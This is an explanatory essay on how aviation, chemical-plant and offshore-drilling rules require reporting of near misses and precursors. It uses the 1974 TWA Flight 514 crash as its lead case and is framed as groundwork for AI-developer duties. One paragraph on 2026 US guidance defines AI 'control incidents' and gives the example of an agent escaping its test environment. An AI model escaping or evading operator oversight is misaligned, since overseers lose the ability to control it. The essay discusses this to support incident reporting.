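# Reporting early warning signs in high-hazard industries, and what it would take to require it of AI developers

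## Early signals and the parts of a reporting duty

An early signal is any event, failure or trend that shows, before anyone is seriously harmed, that an accident has become more likely. Regulators of aviation, chemical plants and offshore drilling require companies to report some of these signals so that others can fix the same weakness before it kills people. Lawmakers have begun to write similar duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. An airliner crash in Virginia in 1974 is a useful first case because several organisations already had the warning, but it did not reach the crew that needed it.

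### The warnings before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. About 44 miles out, the controller cleared the crew for the approach to runway 12. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the runway. The aircraft hit Mount Weather about 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people aboard.

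The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes in the United States. Its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) describes how the pilot and controller each relied on the other to keep the plane clear of the ground. The captain believed that a controller watching him on radar would give him an altitude limit if he needed one. The controller believed that the flight was doing its own navigation and was therefore responsible for avoiding terrain. The chart added to the problem because its side view left out Round Hill, the point that planes on the charted route from the west had to reach before descending below 3,400 feet. The captain saw the 3,400-foot minimum on the overhead view but decided it did not apply because he was not on that route.

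The confusion was years old. In 1967 the US Air Force questioned the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, about who was responsible for keeping aircraft clear of terrain during an approach. The FAA promised to make controllers include altitude information in approach clearances, but the change it made fell short of that. On 1 July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December it sent controllers an internal notice acknowledging "some pilot and controller misunderstanding", which it cancelled the following June. The controllers' handbook in force in 1974 did call for altitude limits, but FAA witnesses read that provision as covering only "radar arrivals", a term the handbook never defined.

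About six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew made the same mistake on the same approach. They descended to 1,800 feet before Round Hill, landed safely, and realized their mistake only when they reviewed the chart. The NTSB did not name the airline, but NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies it as United. Since January 1974, United had run a scheme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without fear of punishment from the company, and this crew used it.

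United followed up on the report by contacting the FAA's tower at Dulles. It understood from the tower that controllers would in future issue this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. United also showed the approach chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent a notice to its own crews. The first item gave an interpretation of the clearance that the TWA captain did not share: "The words 'cleared for approach' generally put the flightcrew on their own."

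United shared the warning with its own pilots, but the tower had also heard about the incident. The usual account, that the warning never left the airline, is therefore only nearly right. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), for example, says that United shared it only with company pilots. FAA witnesses nevertheless testified after the crash that they had not been aware of any potential misunderstanding, and the NTSB rejected that testimony based on the earlier correspondence.

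One more signal came about half an hour before the crash, when the captain of another airliner received a similar clearance, noticed that it gave no altitude, and asked about it. The controller told him the minimum altitude and offered a radar-guided approach, which he accepted.

The Board found that the FAA had contributed to the crash by failing to act on a problem it had known about for several years. Two members dissented. They thought the terminology was clear enough, and blamed the controller for not following his handbook and the pilot for not keeping to the charted minimum altitude or querying the clearance. So even with the wreckage and recordings to examine, the investigators disagreed about what problem the earlier warnings had indicated.

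### Hazard, precursor, near miss, accident

People use these words loosely, and a legal duty cannot. Take a fuel tank whose inlet valve sticks open while the tank is filling. An alarm sounds, and an operator stops the pump by hand before anything spills. That short sequence and the Dulles approach can be placed on one scale:

| Term | Meaning | The tank | Dulles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A standing condition that can lead to harm | A large store of fuel behind a valve that can stick | A phrase that pilots and controllers understood differently, on an approach over high ground |
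| Precursor | An event or failure that forms part of a possible accident sequence | The valve sticks open | A controller clears a distant flight without giving an altitude |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The fuel rises until the alarm sounds and the operator stops the pump | United's crew descends too early and misses the mountain |
| Accident | An event that does serious harm | The fuel overflows and burns someone | Flight 514 |

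The word "incident" has no settled place on this scale. The reporting system that NASA set up after the crash accepts incidents but excludes accidents, so there an incident is less serious than an accident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both near misses and harmful events as incidents, and treat hazards as "issues" that come before incidents. An order to report all incidents is therefore unclear until someone defines the word.

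The tank also shows why near misses are easy to overlook. The alarm worked and the operator did his job, so a manager could reasonably record the afternoon as a success. But the valve still sticks, and next time preventing an overflow may depend on an alarm that nobody has tested. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that redundant layers of protection can obscure danger signals in this way. If the valve sticks three times in a month, the trend is an early signal even if the fuel never comes near the rim.

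The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US federal guidance of 16 October 2026, from the standards institute NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, now defines two kinds of event for AI. A control incident is significant uninstructed action by one or more AI agents that compromises the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires any harm. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and damages nothing has still caused a control incident, although the same event would be a near miss at most on the older scale. A control near miss can therefore be two steps from an accident, and counts of control near misses are not comparable with counts of near misses in aviation.

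### Six parts

A duty to report early signals needs a trigger, a deadline, a recipient, protection for the reporter, analysis, and feedback to others who run the same risk. A failure in any one of these can make the whole duty ineffective.

The trigger is the legal test for which events a company or person must report. Tamuz describes a near-collision between two aircraft over New York's La Guardia airport that controllers did not report because it technically did not fit the definition of an "operational error". She calls this defining a danger away. A broad trigger brings in more noise but can lead to reports of precursors that nobody had thought of, whereas a precisely measured one tends to produce reports of conditions that everybody already knows about.

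A deadline depends on both the time allowed and when that time starts, and the starting point is easily neglected. It can be when the event occurs, when it is detected, or when the company determines that it qualifies. United's crew did not know they had had a near miss until they were on the ground, so a deadline measured from the occurrence would have started running before anyone could have reported it. If the deadline runs from the company's determination, the company can delay reporting indefinitely by not deciding whether the event qualifies.

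The recipient may be a regulator, an accident investigator, an industry body or a neutral intermediary with no power to punish and no commercial interest in the report. Whether people report at all depends on the protection they are given. Witnesses told the NTSB that people were not reporting unsafe conditions to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment.

A single company is weakest at analysis. To United, the October event looked like one crew misreading a chart that its colleagues read correctly. It would have looked quite different alongside the Air Force's questions and TWA's letter. More generally, Tamuz argues that analysts who pool reports nationally can see patterns in rare events that one airline might file as isolated. But if a national system hides airlines' names to encourage reporting, its analysts cannot tell an airline about a fault of its own.

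Feedback has to reach both the people who face the same risk and someone with the authority to remove it. Pilots reported to NASA's system that they had nearly lost control in the wake turbulence of Boeing 757s they were following at the prescribed distance. The analysts noticed the pattern, but the data did not reach the right decision makers at the FAA, and corrective action came only after several accidents.

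Of the parts on this list, the October report had protection and some analysis. It had no trigger or deadline, because the existing rules required crews to report faults in navigation equipment and ground facilities, but the FAA had no formal system for reporting unsafe flight procedures around airports. United shared the report outside the company on its own initiative, with a local control tower. The most important missing part was feedback beyond the airline. United had already written the message, but there was no established channel for getting it to TWA's pilots.

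United had no obligation to warn its competitors about runway 12 and, having decided that its own pilots understood the chart, no strong reason to. It could have warned them without breaking its promise to its pilots not to volunteer anything that would identify them to an outside agency.

It is impossible to know whether the notice would have saved Flight 514. The captain explained away the 3,400 feet on his own chart and might have done the same with a bulletin. The earlier warnings are also a weaker example of missing feedback, because the regulator had them for years. A reporting duty does not by itself make a regulator act. The Air Force had raised the matter in 1967, and the FAA's *Boeing 727-231* records that the agency changed its procedures after the crash so that controllers would issue altitude restrictions on this kind of approach.

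### Learning and accountability

Governments collect reports to learn how to avoid repeating mistakes and to hold someone responsible for them. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine US industries, say that systems serving both purposes are rare because the two often call for opposite designs.

Learning depends on candour from the person who made the mistake, who is often the only one who knows why it seemed reasonable at the time. That person will speak more freely if they cannot lose a licence or a job for it. Accountability requires identifying the person responsible, a rule to judge them by, and some assurance that the guilty cannot stay silent, which is a reason for compulsory reporting to an authority that can punish.

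US aviation has run both designs at the same time for near collisions. As Tamuz explains, a pilot who breaks a rule in a near collision and reports it to the FAA's own system gives the FAA information it can use in enforcement against him. If he reports it to NASA's system instead, he may qualify for limited immunity. The risk of enforcement discourages pilots from filing the reports that the FAA's system was set up to collect.

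Blame also affects how an agency files the reports it receives. When two aircraft came too close, the event was recorded as an "operational error" if the controller was responsible and as a "pilot deviation" if the pilot was. The two kinds of record went into separate databases, which made it harder to look for shared causes. The cause at Dulles lay in the gap between pilot and controller, so a filing system organised by who was at fault would have had no obvious place for it.

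Accountability is still necessary. The number of voluntary reports depends on the incentives to send them, so a regulator cannot use it to judge whether an industry is getting safer or whether one company is worse than the rest. For that it needs counts that do not depend on anyone choosing to report, such as those from automatic monitoring, although these reveal less about causes. The FAA's conduct before 1974 also supports holding somebody to account, because it had been told about the problem and did not fix it. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both learning and accountability may have to build separate systems for them. That seems right, but it would be hard to decide which events belong in which system, and a company that could report an event to either will prefer the more lenient one.

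### Why regulators depend on early signals

An industry whose errors kill hundreds of people cannot learn by trial and error as most industries do, and if it is reasonably safe, it has few errors to study. Tamuz lists the difficulties with relying on accidents. There are too few to show a pattern. In any single accident, it is hard to separate the conditions that mattered from those that were merely present. The parties, facing claims for damages, may also obscure the causes while they fight over blame.

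Near misses are more plentiful, and the people involved are alive to describe them. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this helps. Let *p* be the chance that one occurrence of a dangerous mistake ends in an accident, and *r* the share of the harmless occurrences that somebody reports. If the occurrences are independent, the chance that at least one report arrives before the first accident is

*r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*].

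Suppose a mistake is fatal one time in a hundred, so that on average 99 crews survive it before one crashes. If only one in ten surviving crews reports it, the chance of a warning before the first crash is about 91%. If one in a hundred reports it, the chance is still about 50%. But if the mistake is fatal half the time, one-in-ten reporting gives a warning in only about 9% of cases, and a regulator would do better to look earlier, for the precursors and hazards that make the mistake possible.

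The formula counts only whether a report arrives. It also assumes that the harmless cases and the fatal one come from the same mistake and differ only by luck. Tamuz notes that engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have long assumed this. At Dulles the assumption held almost perfectly. Two crews received the same clearance for the same approach and chose the same wrong altitude within six weeks of each other, and the first crew filed a report.

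## Which events must be reported in aviation

In 1974, no rule required the United crew to report that they had descended too early on the approach to Dulles. Today, a European crew would have to report the same mistake. An American crew could report it voluntarily, but none of the three main reporting duties that US rules place on airlines and manufacturers would cover it.

Europe and the United States both implement the Chicago Convention of 1944. The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, which sets standards for national governments in annexes to the convention. Annex 13 covers accidents and "serious incidents", meaning incidents in which an accident was highly probable. *Comparative Analysis of Aviation Safety Information Feedback Systems* (Funahashi, 2010) explains that the country where the event happened receives the report,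 its investigators identify probable causes and make recommendations, and its aviation authority acts on them. This approach is reactive because it begins only after an accident or something close to one.

Annex 19, adopted in 2013 to cover safety management, requires each government to run both a mandatory and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, but gives governments considerable freedom to decide which lesser events companies must report. Funahashi compared the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan and found that their voluntary systems differed more than their mandatory ones. Even so, European and American mandatory rules differ widely on who must report, what they must report, and how soon.

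### The European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that "if not corrected or addressed, could endanger" one. This definition covers precursors and near misses as well as accidents.

The mandatory duty is narrower than the definition. It applies only to occurrences that may be a significant risk to aviation safety and that fall into certain categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the occurrences in each category. The list for operating aircraft had 73 items when the Commission adopted it. Most items, such as any rejected take-off or any use of the crew's oxygen system, require little judgement. Nine apply only if the event "has or could have endangered" the aircraft or a person.

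One of those nine is misinterpreting a radio message, which is what United's crew did with their clearance. A separate list, for air navigation services, includes misleading information from charts. The Dulles chart, which left Round Hill out of its side view, might have been reportable under that list before any crew misread it.

The duty to report falls first on individuals, including the captain, the mechanic who signs an aircraft back into service, the air traffic controller, and the ground worker who de-ices or tows the plane. Each must report an occurrence within 72 hours of learning of it, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours from learning of it to send the details to the national aviation authority, or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) if EASA certified the company. If the captain and the airline both take the full 72 hours, the regulator receives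 the report six days after the captain noticed the problem.

The company must also analyse what it has collected. If it finds an actual or potential risk, it has 30 days from the employee's report to send the authority its preliminary results and any action it plans. Final results are due, in principle, within three months. The authority must step in if the company's remedy is inadequate. These deadlines apply only to the company, however. When somebody reports directly to the authority, the authority need only act "in a timely manner", so a regulator could study a warning for years, as the FAA did after TWA's letter of 1970, without missing a fixed deadline.

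Companies and governments must also run voluntary systems for reporting everything outside the lists, including hazards that have not yet produced any event. Employees can choose whether to file these reports, but once a company holds one that may involve an actual or potential safety risk, the European Union requires it to pass the details on. The regulation also protects against punishment for honest mistakes and requires each stored report to carry a risk rating.

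### The United States

US rules place the main reporting duties on companies and split them by purpose. The duty with the shortest deadline is meant to help accident investigators get to the evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), the operator of an aircraft must immediately notify the nearest NTSB office of any accident and of any event on a fixed list. The list includes events that must be reported even if no one was injured, such as a flight-control malfunction, a fire in flight, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on a taxiway.

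The same rule defines an "incident" as something that "affects or could affect the safety of operations", which is about as broad as Europe's definition of an occurrence. But an operator has to notify the NTSB of an incident only if it is on the list, even if the incident was dangerous. The operator must keep the wreckage, recordings and records until the NTSB takes or releases them. It must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after a listed incident it must file one only if the NTSB asks.

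The NTSB adds to the list when it finds gaps. Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010), a law firm's note to clients, describes six kinds of incident added that year. One was an internal engine failure that throws out debris anywhere except through the exhaust. The FAA already required reports of engine failures, but the NTSB had lost critical evidence because it learned of them too late. The firm warned operators not to assume that reporting to the FAA also meets their duty to report to the NTSB.

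Manufacturers report to the FAA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* lists 13 kinds of occurrence, such as an engine failure or a flight-control fault that interferes with normal control. The company holding the design approval must report a failure in its product that it determines has caused one of them. It must also report a defect that it determines could cause one, if the product has already left its quality system. It must report within 24 hours of making either determination, but the rule does not limit how long it can take to decide.

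Airlines send the FAA a third kind of notice, the service difficulty report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records and Reports* (1964) lists 17 kinds of equipment failure, among them false fire warnings, cracks beyond the permitted size, and any fault that leads the crew to take emergency action in flight. An airline must also report any other fault that "in its opinion" has endangered or may endanger an aircraft. It must report even when some of the facts are missing, and send the missing facts when it gets them. Lesser mechanical trouble that interrupts a flight goes into a monthly summary.

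| Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: captain, mechanic, controller or other named person | An occurrence on the EU lists | 72 hours from becoming aware | Normally the employer |
| EU: airline, manufacturer or other organisation | An occurrence reported to it under the mandatory system | 72 hours from becoming aware | National authority, or EASA for companies that EASA certified |
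| EU: the same organisation, following up | Its analysis finds an actual or potential risk | 30 days for preliminary results and in principle three months for final ones, from the employee's report | The same authority |
| US: aircraft operator | An accident, or an event on the NTSB's list | Immediately | Nearest NTSB office |
| US: manufacturer | A failure that caused one of 13 kinds of occurrence, or a defect that could | 24 hours from its determination | FAA |
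| US: airline | One of 17 kinds of equipment failure, or another that in its opinion may endanger an aircraft | 96 hours from the end of the 24-hour period in which it occurred or was found | FAA offices in Oklahoma City |

These triggers have been stable. The current EU regulation was last revised in 2018, and its lists in 2022. The NTSB last changed its list in 2015. As of mid-2026, the FAA had last changed the reporting duty for manufacturers in 2018 and the one for airlines in 2022.

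After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered the FAA to require manufacturers to have safety management systems, through which companies look for hazards themselves. The FAA did so in 2024 by extending a rule that already covered airlines, and existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to put their systems into effect. *Safety Management Systems* (2015), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each manufacturer to give employees a confidential way to report hazards and concerns without fear of reprisal. Manufacturers that both design and build a product must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months. Employees are not limited to a list of reportable events, so the summaries could include a weakness that has not yet caused a failure. But the FAA may not learn of a concern for months, and a summary may leave out details that an FAA engineer would need to connect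 it with other information.

The rule also requires a company that identifies a hazard in its operating environment to notify any "interfacing person" who could deal with it, meaning a person or firm that contributes to the safety of the company's own products and services. The rule sets no deadline for the notice. Today it would require a call like the one United made to the Dulles tower in 1974, but probably not a warning to TWA, because TWA contributed nothing to the safety of United's flights.

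### A flight-control fault under both systems

Suppose an airliner's ailerons, the wing panels that roll the aircraft, jam during a climb at 10:00 on a Monday. The captain cannot level the wings normally. The crew work through an emergency checklist, switch off the faulty part and regain control. They land at their destination with nobody hurt and nothing else damaged.

In Europe the captain must report the jam, because the European Commission's list of reportable events includes jammed flight controls. The captain has until 10:00 on Thursday to report to the airline. If the airline first learns of the jam from a report made at that deadline, it has until 10:00 on Sunday to inform its national authority. More likely, a mechanic will have seen the fault in the aircraft's log on Monday, and the airline's 72 hours will have started then. Engineers at the manufacturer must also report any fault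 they learn of that has caused or may cause an unsafe condition, and their company then reports it to EASA. The 30 days and three months for analysis follow. If the jam made an accident highly probable, it was also a serious incident, and the safety investigation authority must be told without delay.

In the United States, the airline has to call the NTSB on Monday. The first incident on the NTSB's list is "flight control system malfunction or failure", which applies regardless of severity. The airline must also send the FAA a service difficulty report, because the crew took emergency action. The reporting day runs from 09:00 to 09:00, so the 96 hours for filing begin on Tuesday morning and end on Saturday morning. Because the deadline falls on a Saturday, the airline can file on the following Monday, so the FAA may receive the details a week after the jam.

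Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the manufacturer does not have to report this failure if the airline has already told the FAA or the NTSB. It must still report if it determines that a design defect could cause the same jam on other aircraft. The report about the defect is the more valuable of the two, and the manufacturer controls its timing.

A similar exemption covers airlines that hold design approvals for parts or modifications. When the FAA drafted the manufacturers' rule, commenters objected that these airlines would have to report the same failure twice, and the FAA agreed. Under the current airlines' rule, such an airline need not file a service difficulty report if it has notified the NTSB. But unlike the notice to the NTSB, a service difficulty report must identify the failed part and its apparent cause, so the exemption can deprive analysts of the details they would need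 to notice that the same part keeps failing.

Both systems can apply to one flight. If the ailerons jammed on a European airline's aircraft over Chicago, the airline would have to notify the NTSB immediately, and the captain would also have to file a report under EU rules.

Both systems require a report of the jammed ailerons. Suppose the crew also began with the wrong checklist and lost a minute before finding the right one. The European list includes failure to apply the correct emergency procedure, so the captain would have to report that too. Under the American rules, a regulator would learn of the checklist mistake only if someone reported it voluntarily. If other crews were also choosing the wrong checklist, the FAA could receive a series of accurate reports about jammed ailerons without learning that the checklists were confusing.

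Or suppose that nothing jams, but one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems fails while the other two keep moving the controls. The pilots see a warning light but feel no difference. The European list includes loss of redundancy. The NTSB's list includes a hydraulic failure only if it leaves a large aircraft relying for some time on its last hydraulic or mechanical system. The airline would report the failure to the FAA if it thought the failure might endanger the aircraft. Otherwise, the failure would appear only in the monthly summary, in much less detail, and only if it interrupted the flight. As with the fuel tank's alarm, the precursor is easy to overlook because the backups work.

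Neither system can do much about a fault that nobody recognises. If a captain feels the controls stiffen briefly and attributes it to turbulence, the captain is not aware of an occurrence, so the time limit for reporting it does not begin.

### Closed lists and open tests

Europe and the United States both use a mix of closed lists and open tests. Europe's broad definition does not by itself trigger the mandatory duty, but some of the listed items are open-ended. One covers any occurrence in which human performance "could have contributed to an accident or a serious incident", and another covers any defect in a product that may result in an unsafe condition. The American duties contain open tests for faulty equipment, one applied by the airline and one by the manufacturer. They have none for a human mistake or a confusing procedure, so they would not cover what happened to United's crew.

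A closed list makes it clearer what must be reported. A mechanic can establish whether a fire warning was false without judging how dangerous it was. An inspector can find missing reports by comparing an airline's maintenance logs with the reports it filed. Annual counts are also easier to compare when the definition stays the same. If the duty instead depends on the airline's opinion, an airline that honestly but wrongly thought a fault harmless has not broken the rule by failing to report it. To prove a violation, an inspector would have to show that the airline did not believe the fault was harmless.

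Even a closed list can leave some doubt about which events must be reported. Collision-avoidance equipment in the cockpit sometimes orders pilots to climb or descend away from another aircraft. Europe's list includes every such order. The NTSB's list includes one only if the aircraft was on an instrument flight plan and obeying was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision. The American wording excludes harmless alerts, but someone at the airline has to judge how close the aircraft came to colliding before deciding whether to report the order.

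A closed list covers only the events that the people who wrote it thought of beforehand. If a mistake is missing from the list and crews have no other way to report it, there is no chance of a warning before the first crash, however many crews make the mistake and survive. An open test gives some chance of a warning even if few events are reported, so it can be worth having even if people apply it very badly. Voluntary reporting narrows the gap, but only if someone chooses to report an event that isn't on the list.

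An open test has drawbacks too. People who are afraid of leaving something out may report trivial events, and somebody has to read all the reports. Europe's long lists create much the same problem, since most rejected take-offs and bird strikes are not warnings of anything new.

The bigger difficulty is who applies the "could endanger" test. It would have added little if United had applied it, because the airline might sincerely have decided that the October descent could not endanger an aircraft, since its other pilots had read the chart correctly. The European Union reduces this risk by requiring the captain to report first and the airline to forward what the captain reports under the mandatory system. Under those rules, United could still have decided that the chart was clear, but the regulator would have had the crew's report within six days and could have asked to see the company's analysis.

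## Which events must be reported in chemical plants and offshore drilling

Even the narrower American aviation rules require an airline to tell the government about a jammed flight control that hurt nobody. Under American rules for chemical plants, a company must investigate its near misses but can usually keep the findings to itself. The rules for offshore platforms are closer to those for aircraft, so a company may have to report a gas leak that it could have kept private at a chemical plant.

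### Chemical plants in the United States

The process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies to plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic, reactive or flammable chemicals. *Incident Investigation* (1996), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, reprints the rule's clause on near misses. Employers must investigate every incident that "resulted in, or could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release. The investigation must start within 48 hours, and the team must include someone who knows the process and must write a report.

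The trigger is about as broad as Europe's "could endanger" test in aviation, but it starts an investigation inside the company. The employer doesn't have to send the report to OSHA. An inspector can ask for it, but needs a reason to visit the plant and has to know what to ask for.

The employer also decides which events pass the test. SAFTENG's *PSM and Incident Investigations (Wilfull; $70K)*, a post on a trade blog, reproduces an OSHA citation against a company that got this wrong. Its plant had recurring trouble with stirring, overheating and emergency stops, and the company treated each case as routine maintenance. As with the sticking valve on the fuel tank, the early signal was the trend rather than any one fault. OSHA cited the company for failing to investigate these events as incidents, and classed the violation as wilful.

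The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect people outside the plant. eCFR's *Incident investigation*, as in force in June 2026, uses almost the same trigger and the same 48-hour deadline. The company must act on the findings, review them with the workers whose jobs they affect, and keep the report for five years. It doesn't have to file the report with EPA. Companies do send EPA a five-year accident history, but it covers only releases that caused deaths, injuries, evacuations or significant damage.

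In 2024 EPA added a requirement to find root causes, using a recognised method, and to finish the report within 12 months. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (2026), companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply. But the requirement applies only to events serious enough to go into the accident history. When a company investigates a near miss, it can stop at the factors that contributed to it.

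The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is the chemical industry's counterpart to the NTSB. WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026) reports that it has a budget of around $14 million and fewer than 50 employees. Congress created the board in 1990 through a law that also required it to write a reporting rule. According to CSB's *Incident Report Rule Form*, the rule did not take effect until 23 March 2020.

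Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2024), a plant must report an accidental release only if it causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. An injury is serious if it leads to death or formal admission to a hospital, so an injury that doctors treat before sending the worker home doesn't count. The plant must report within eight hours of the release. Estimating the damage may take longer, so the plant can correct its report without penalty for 30 days.

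Federal law requires plants to immediately notify the National Response Center, the government's line for reporting spills, when they release more than a set quantity of certain hazardous chemicals, even if no one is hurt. A plant that has done this can satisfy the CSB's own reporting rule by sending it the center's reference number within 30 minutes. The notice to the center is mainly meant to start an emergency response. This federal requirement doesn't cover near misses in which nothing escaped, and the law behind it excludes natural gas.

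There is a reasonable case for keeping near-miss reports inside the company. Engineers can write more frankly when they aren't writing for a regulator. The rule can also cover a broad range of events without creating much work for the government, since regulators don't have to read thousands of reports. But if a company investigates badly, or decides that an event could not reasonably have led to a catastrophe, nobody outside is likely to notice until there is an accident.

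### The 2026 proposal

In February 2026 EPA proposed to undo much of what it had added in 2024. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would keep the duty to investigate near misses and, according to the consultancy ALL4, the 2027 deadline for root-cause analysis. It would remove some other ways for a warning to get attention.

EPA has proposed removing the requirements that companies give employees a way to report unresolved safety concerns and that they document why they declined a recommendation from their own hazard reviews. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reports that EPA considers the employee provisions an administrative burden without matching safety benefits. The 2024 rule also lets a regulator order an outside audit because of "conditions at the stationary source that could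 lead to an accidental release", so it can act before an accident happens. EPA says that it still agrees with the idea, but that companies can't know what to expect unless the conditions are defined, and it proposes dropping this power. Outside audits would then either disappear from the rule or apply only to plants with two reportable accidents in five years.

EPA admits that it can't predict which plants will have a second accident. Of the 801 plants that had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 522 did not have another within ten years. EPA reasonably uses this to argue against auditing every plant that has had one accident, but about a third of the 801 did have another. Near-miss reports, which the companies have and EPA doesn't, might help EPA tell the two groups apart.

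The EPA's other main evidence is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 rule could have had much effect, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. This suggests that the older rules were not failing badly, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining plants came close to an accident. The CSB called the rollback "a significant step backwards", WTOP News reports.

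As of August 2026, EPA had received about 31,000 comments and expected to issue a final rule late in the year. Companies still had to follow the existing rule. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reports that the White House had proposed ending the CSB's funding for the second year running, arguing that EPA can do the same work, and that a House committee had voted to keep the funding at $14 million. If Congress sided with the White House, no agency would be left to receive the reports that the eight-hour rule requires.

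### Chemical plants in Europe

The European Union regulates similar plants through the Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after the Italian town that a dioxin cloud contaminated in 1976. A plant's operator must tell the national authority about a major accident as soon as practicable. The directive defines a major accident as a large emission, fire or explosion that leads to serious danger, so in principle an emission can qualify without injuring anyone.

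National governments then pass the more serious cases on to the European Commission within a year. The thresholds in Annex VI of the directive include one death, six people in hospital for at least 24 hours, or €2 million of damage inside the plant. A government must also report an accident in which at least 5% of a specified quantity of a dangerous substance escapes or burns, even if it does no damage. For natural gas, this threshold is 10 tonnes.

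Under Annex VI, governments "should" also notify the Commission of near misses they regard as being "of particular technical interest" for preventing major accidents. This is sensible because a new kind of failure can matter more than a large but familiar one. But for a near miss to reach the Commission, the plant has to tell an official about it, which the directive does not clearly require, and the official has to find it interesting. The directive does require plants to have internal procedures for reporting near misses, particularly when a protective device has failed, and it requires inspectors to look into serious ones. Individual countries can also require more.

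The United Kingdom's 2013 regulations on injuries and dangerous occurrences list events that employers must report to the safety regulator even if nobody was hurt. One is the sudden, uncontrolled release of at least 10 kilograms of flammable gas inside a building, or at least 500 kilograms in the open air. Another is the failure of a pressure vessel or its pipework, if the failure could have killed someone. The employer must notify the regulator without delay and send a report within 10 days.

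A manager can apply the weight limits with a flow meter and a calculator, and an inspector can check the result. The limits also reflect the greater danger of gas trapped by walls. But like any closed list, they leave some events out. If a valve jams and an operator notices in time, no gas escapes, so there is no weight to measure.

### What the industry counts for itself

Oil and chemical companies share a method for counting these smaller events. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the CSB recommended that the industry develop standard safety indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, which sorts events into four tiers.

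| Tier | What it counts | Example | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | A leak of at least 500 kg of flammable gas within an hour, outdoors, or one that kills a worker | The public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak of at least 50 kg of the same gas | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | A tank fills past its safe limit, or a relief valve has to open | The plant and company |
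| 4 | Weaknesses in how the plant is run | Overdue inspections of safety equipment | The plant and company |

Tier 1 includes releases that hurt nobody, as long as they are large enough. This makes it a better measure than injuries alone, since whether a gas cloud ignites is partly luck. Most near misses and precursors belong in Tier 3, and Tier 4 covers the hazards behind them.

So the public sees the events that have already become releases, and the plant keeps the earlier signals. The institute had a technical reason for this. Each plant sets its own safe operating limits, so a plant with cautious limits will record more Tier 3 events than a careless one. Outsiders comparing the two could easily conclude that the careful plant was the dangerous one, which would give the careful plant's managers a reason to loosen their limits. A regulator could still read the reports behind the counts,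 because it can learn that a certain type of relief valve keeps sticking without knowing which plant is safer.

### US offshore platforms

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) regulates oil and gas platforms in US federal waters. Its rules sort reportable events into two groups (30 CFR 250.188).

An operator must speak to BSEE's district manager immediately about the more urgent incidents, and follow up in writing within 15 days. These include deaths, injuries that require evacuation, all fires and explosions, and any loss of control over a well. They also include some events that must be reported even if nobody is hurt, such as structural damage, any incident involving a crane, and any incident that damages or disables safety equipment.

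The other group of events requires only the written report, also within 15 days. It includes less serious injuries, damage above $25,000, and any event that makes the crew gather for evacuation, except bad weather or a drill. It also includes every gas release that shuts down equipment or a process. The duty to report these releases is the clearest difference between platforms and US chemical plants, because it doesn't depend on injury, damage or a judgement about what could have happened.

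But the trigger depends on a response to the leak. Suppose gas escapes from a loose fitting and the detectors miss it, so nothing shuts down. The wind carries the gas away, and a worker finds the fitting the next day. This is arguably a worse sign than a leak the detectors caught, yet it doesn't clearly meet the trigger. A trigger based on the amount of gas would cover both leaks, although somebody would still have to find the one the detectors missed and estimate its size.

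BSEE also requires operators to report failures of blowout preventers, even when nothing has escaped. A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of a well that can seal it if oil and gas start forcing their way up. The one on BP's Macondo well failed to seal the well in 2010. Section 250.730 defines a failure as any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting its functional specification, so a leaking seal can count even if it was found in a test and the valve would still have closed. The operator must notify BSEE and the manufacturer in writing within 30 days of discovering and identifying the failure, and must then investigate the cause.

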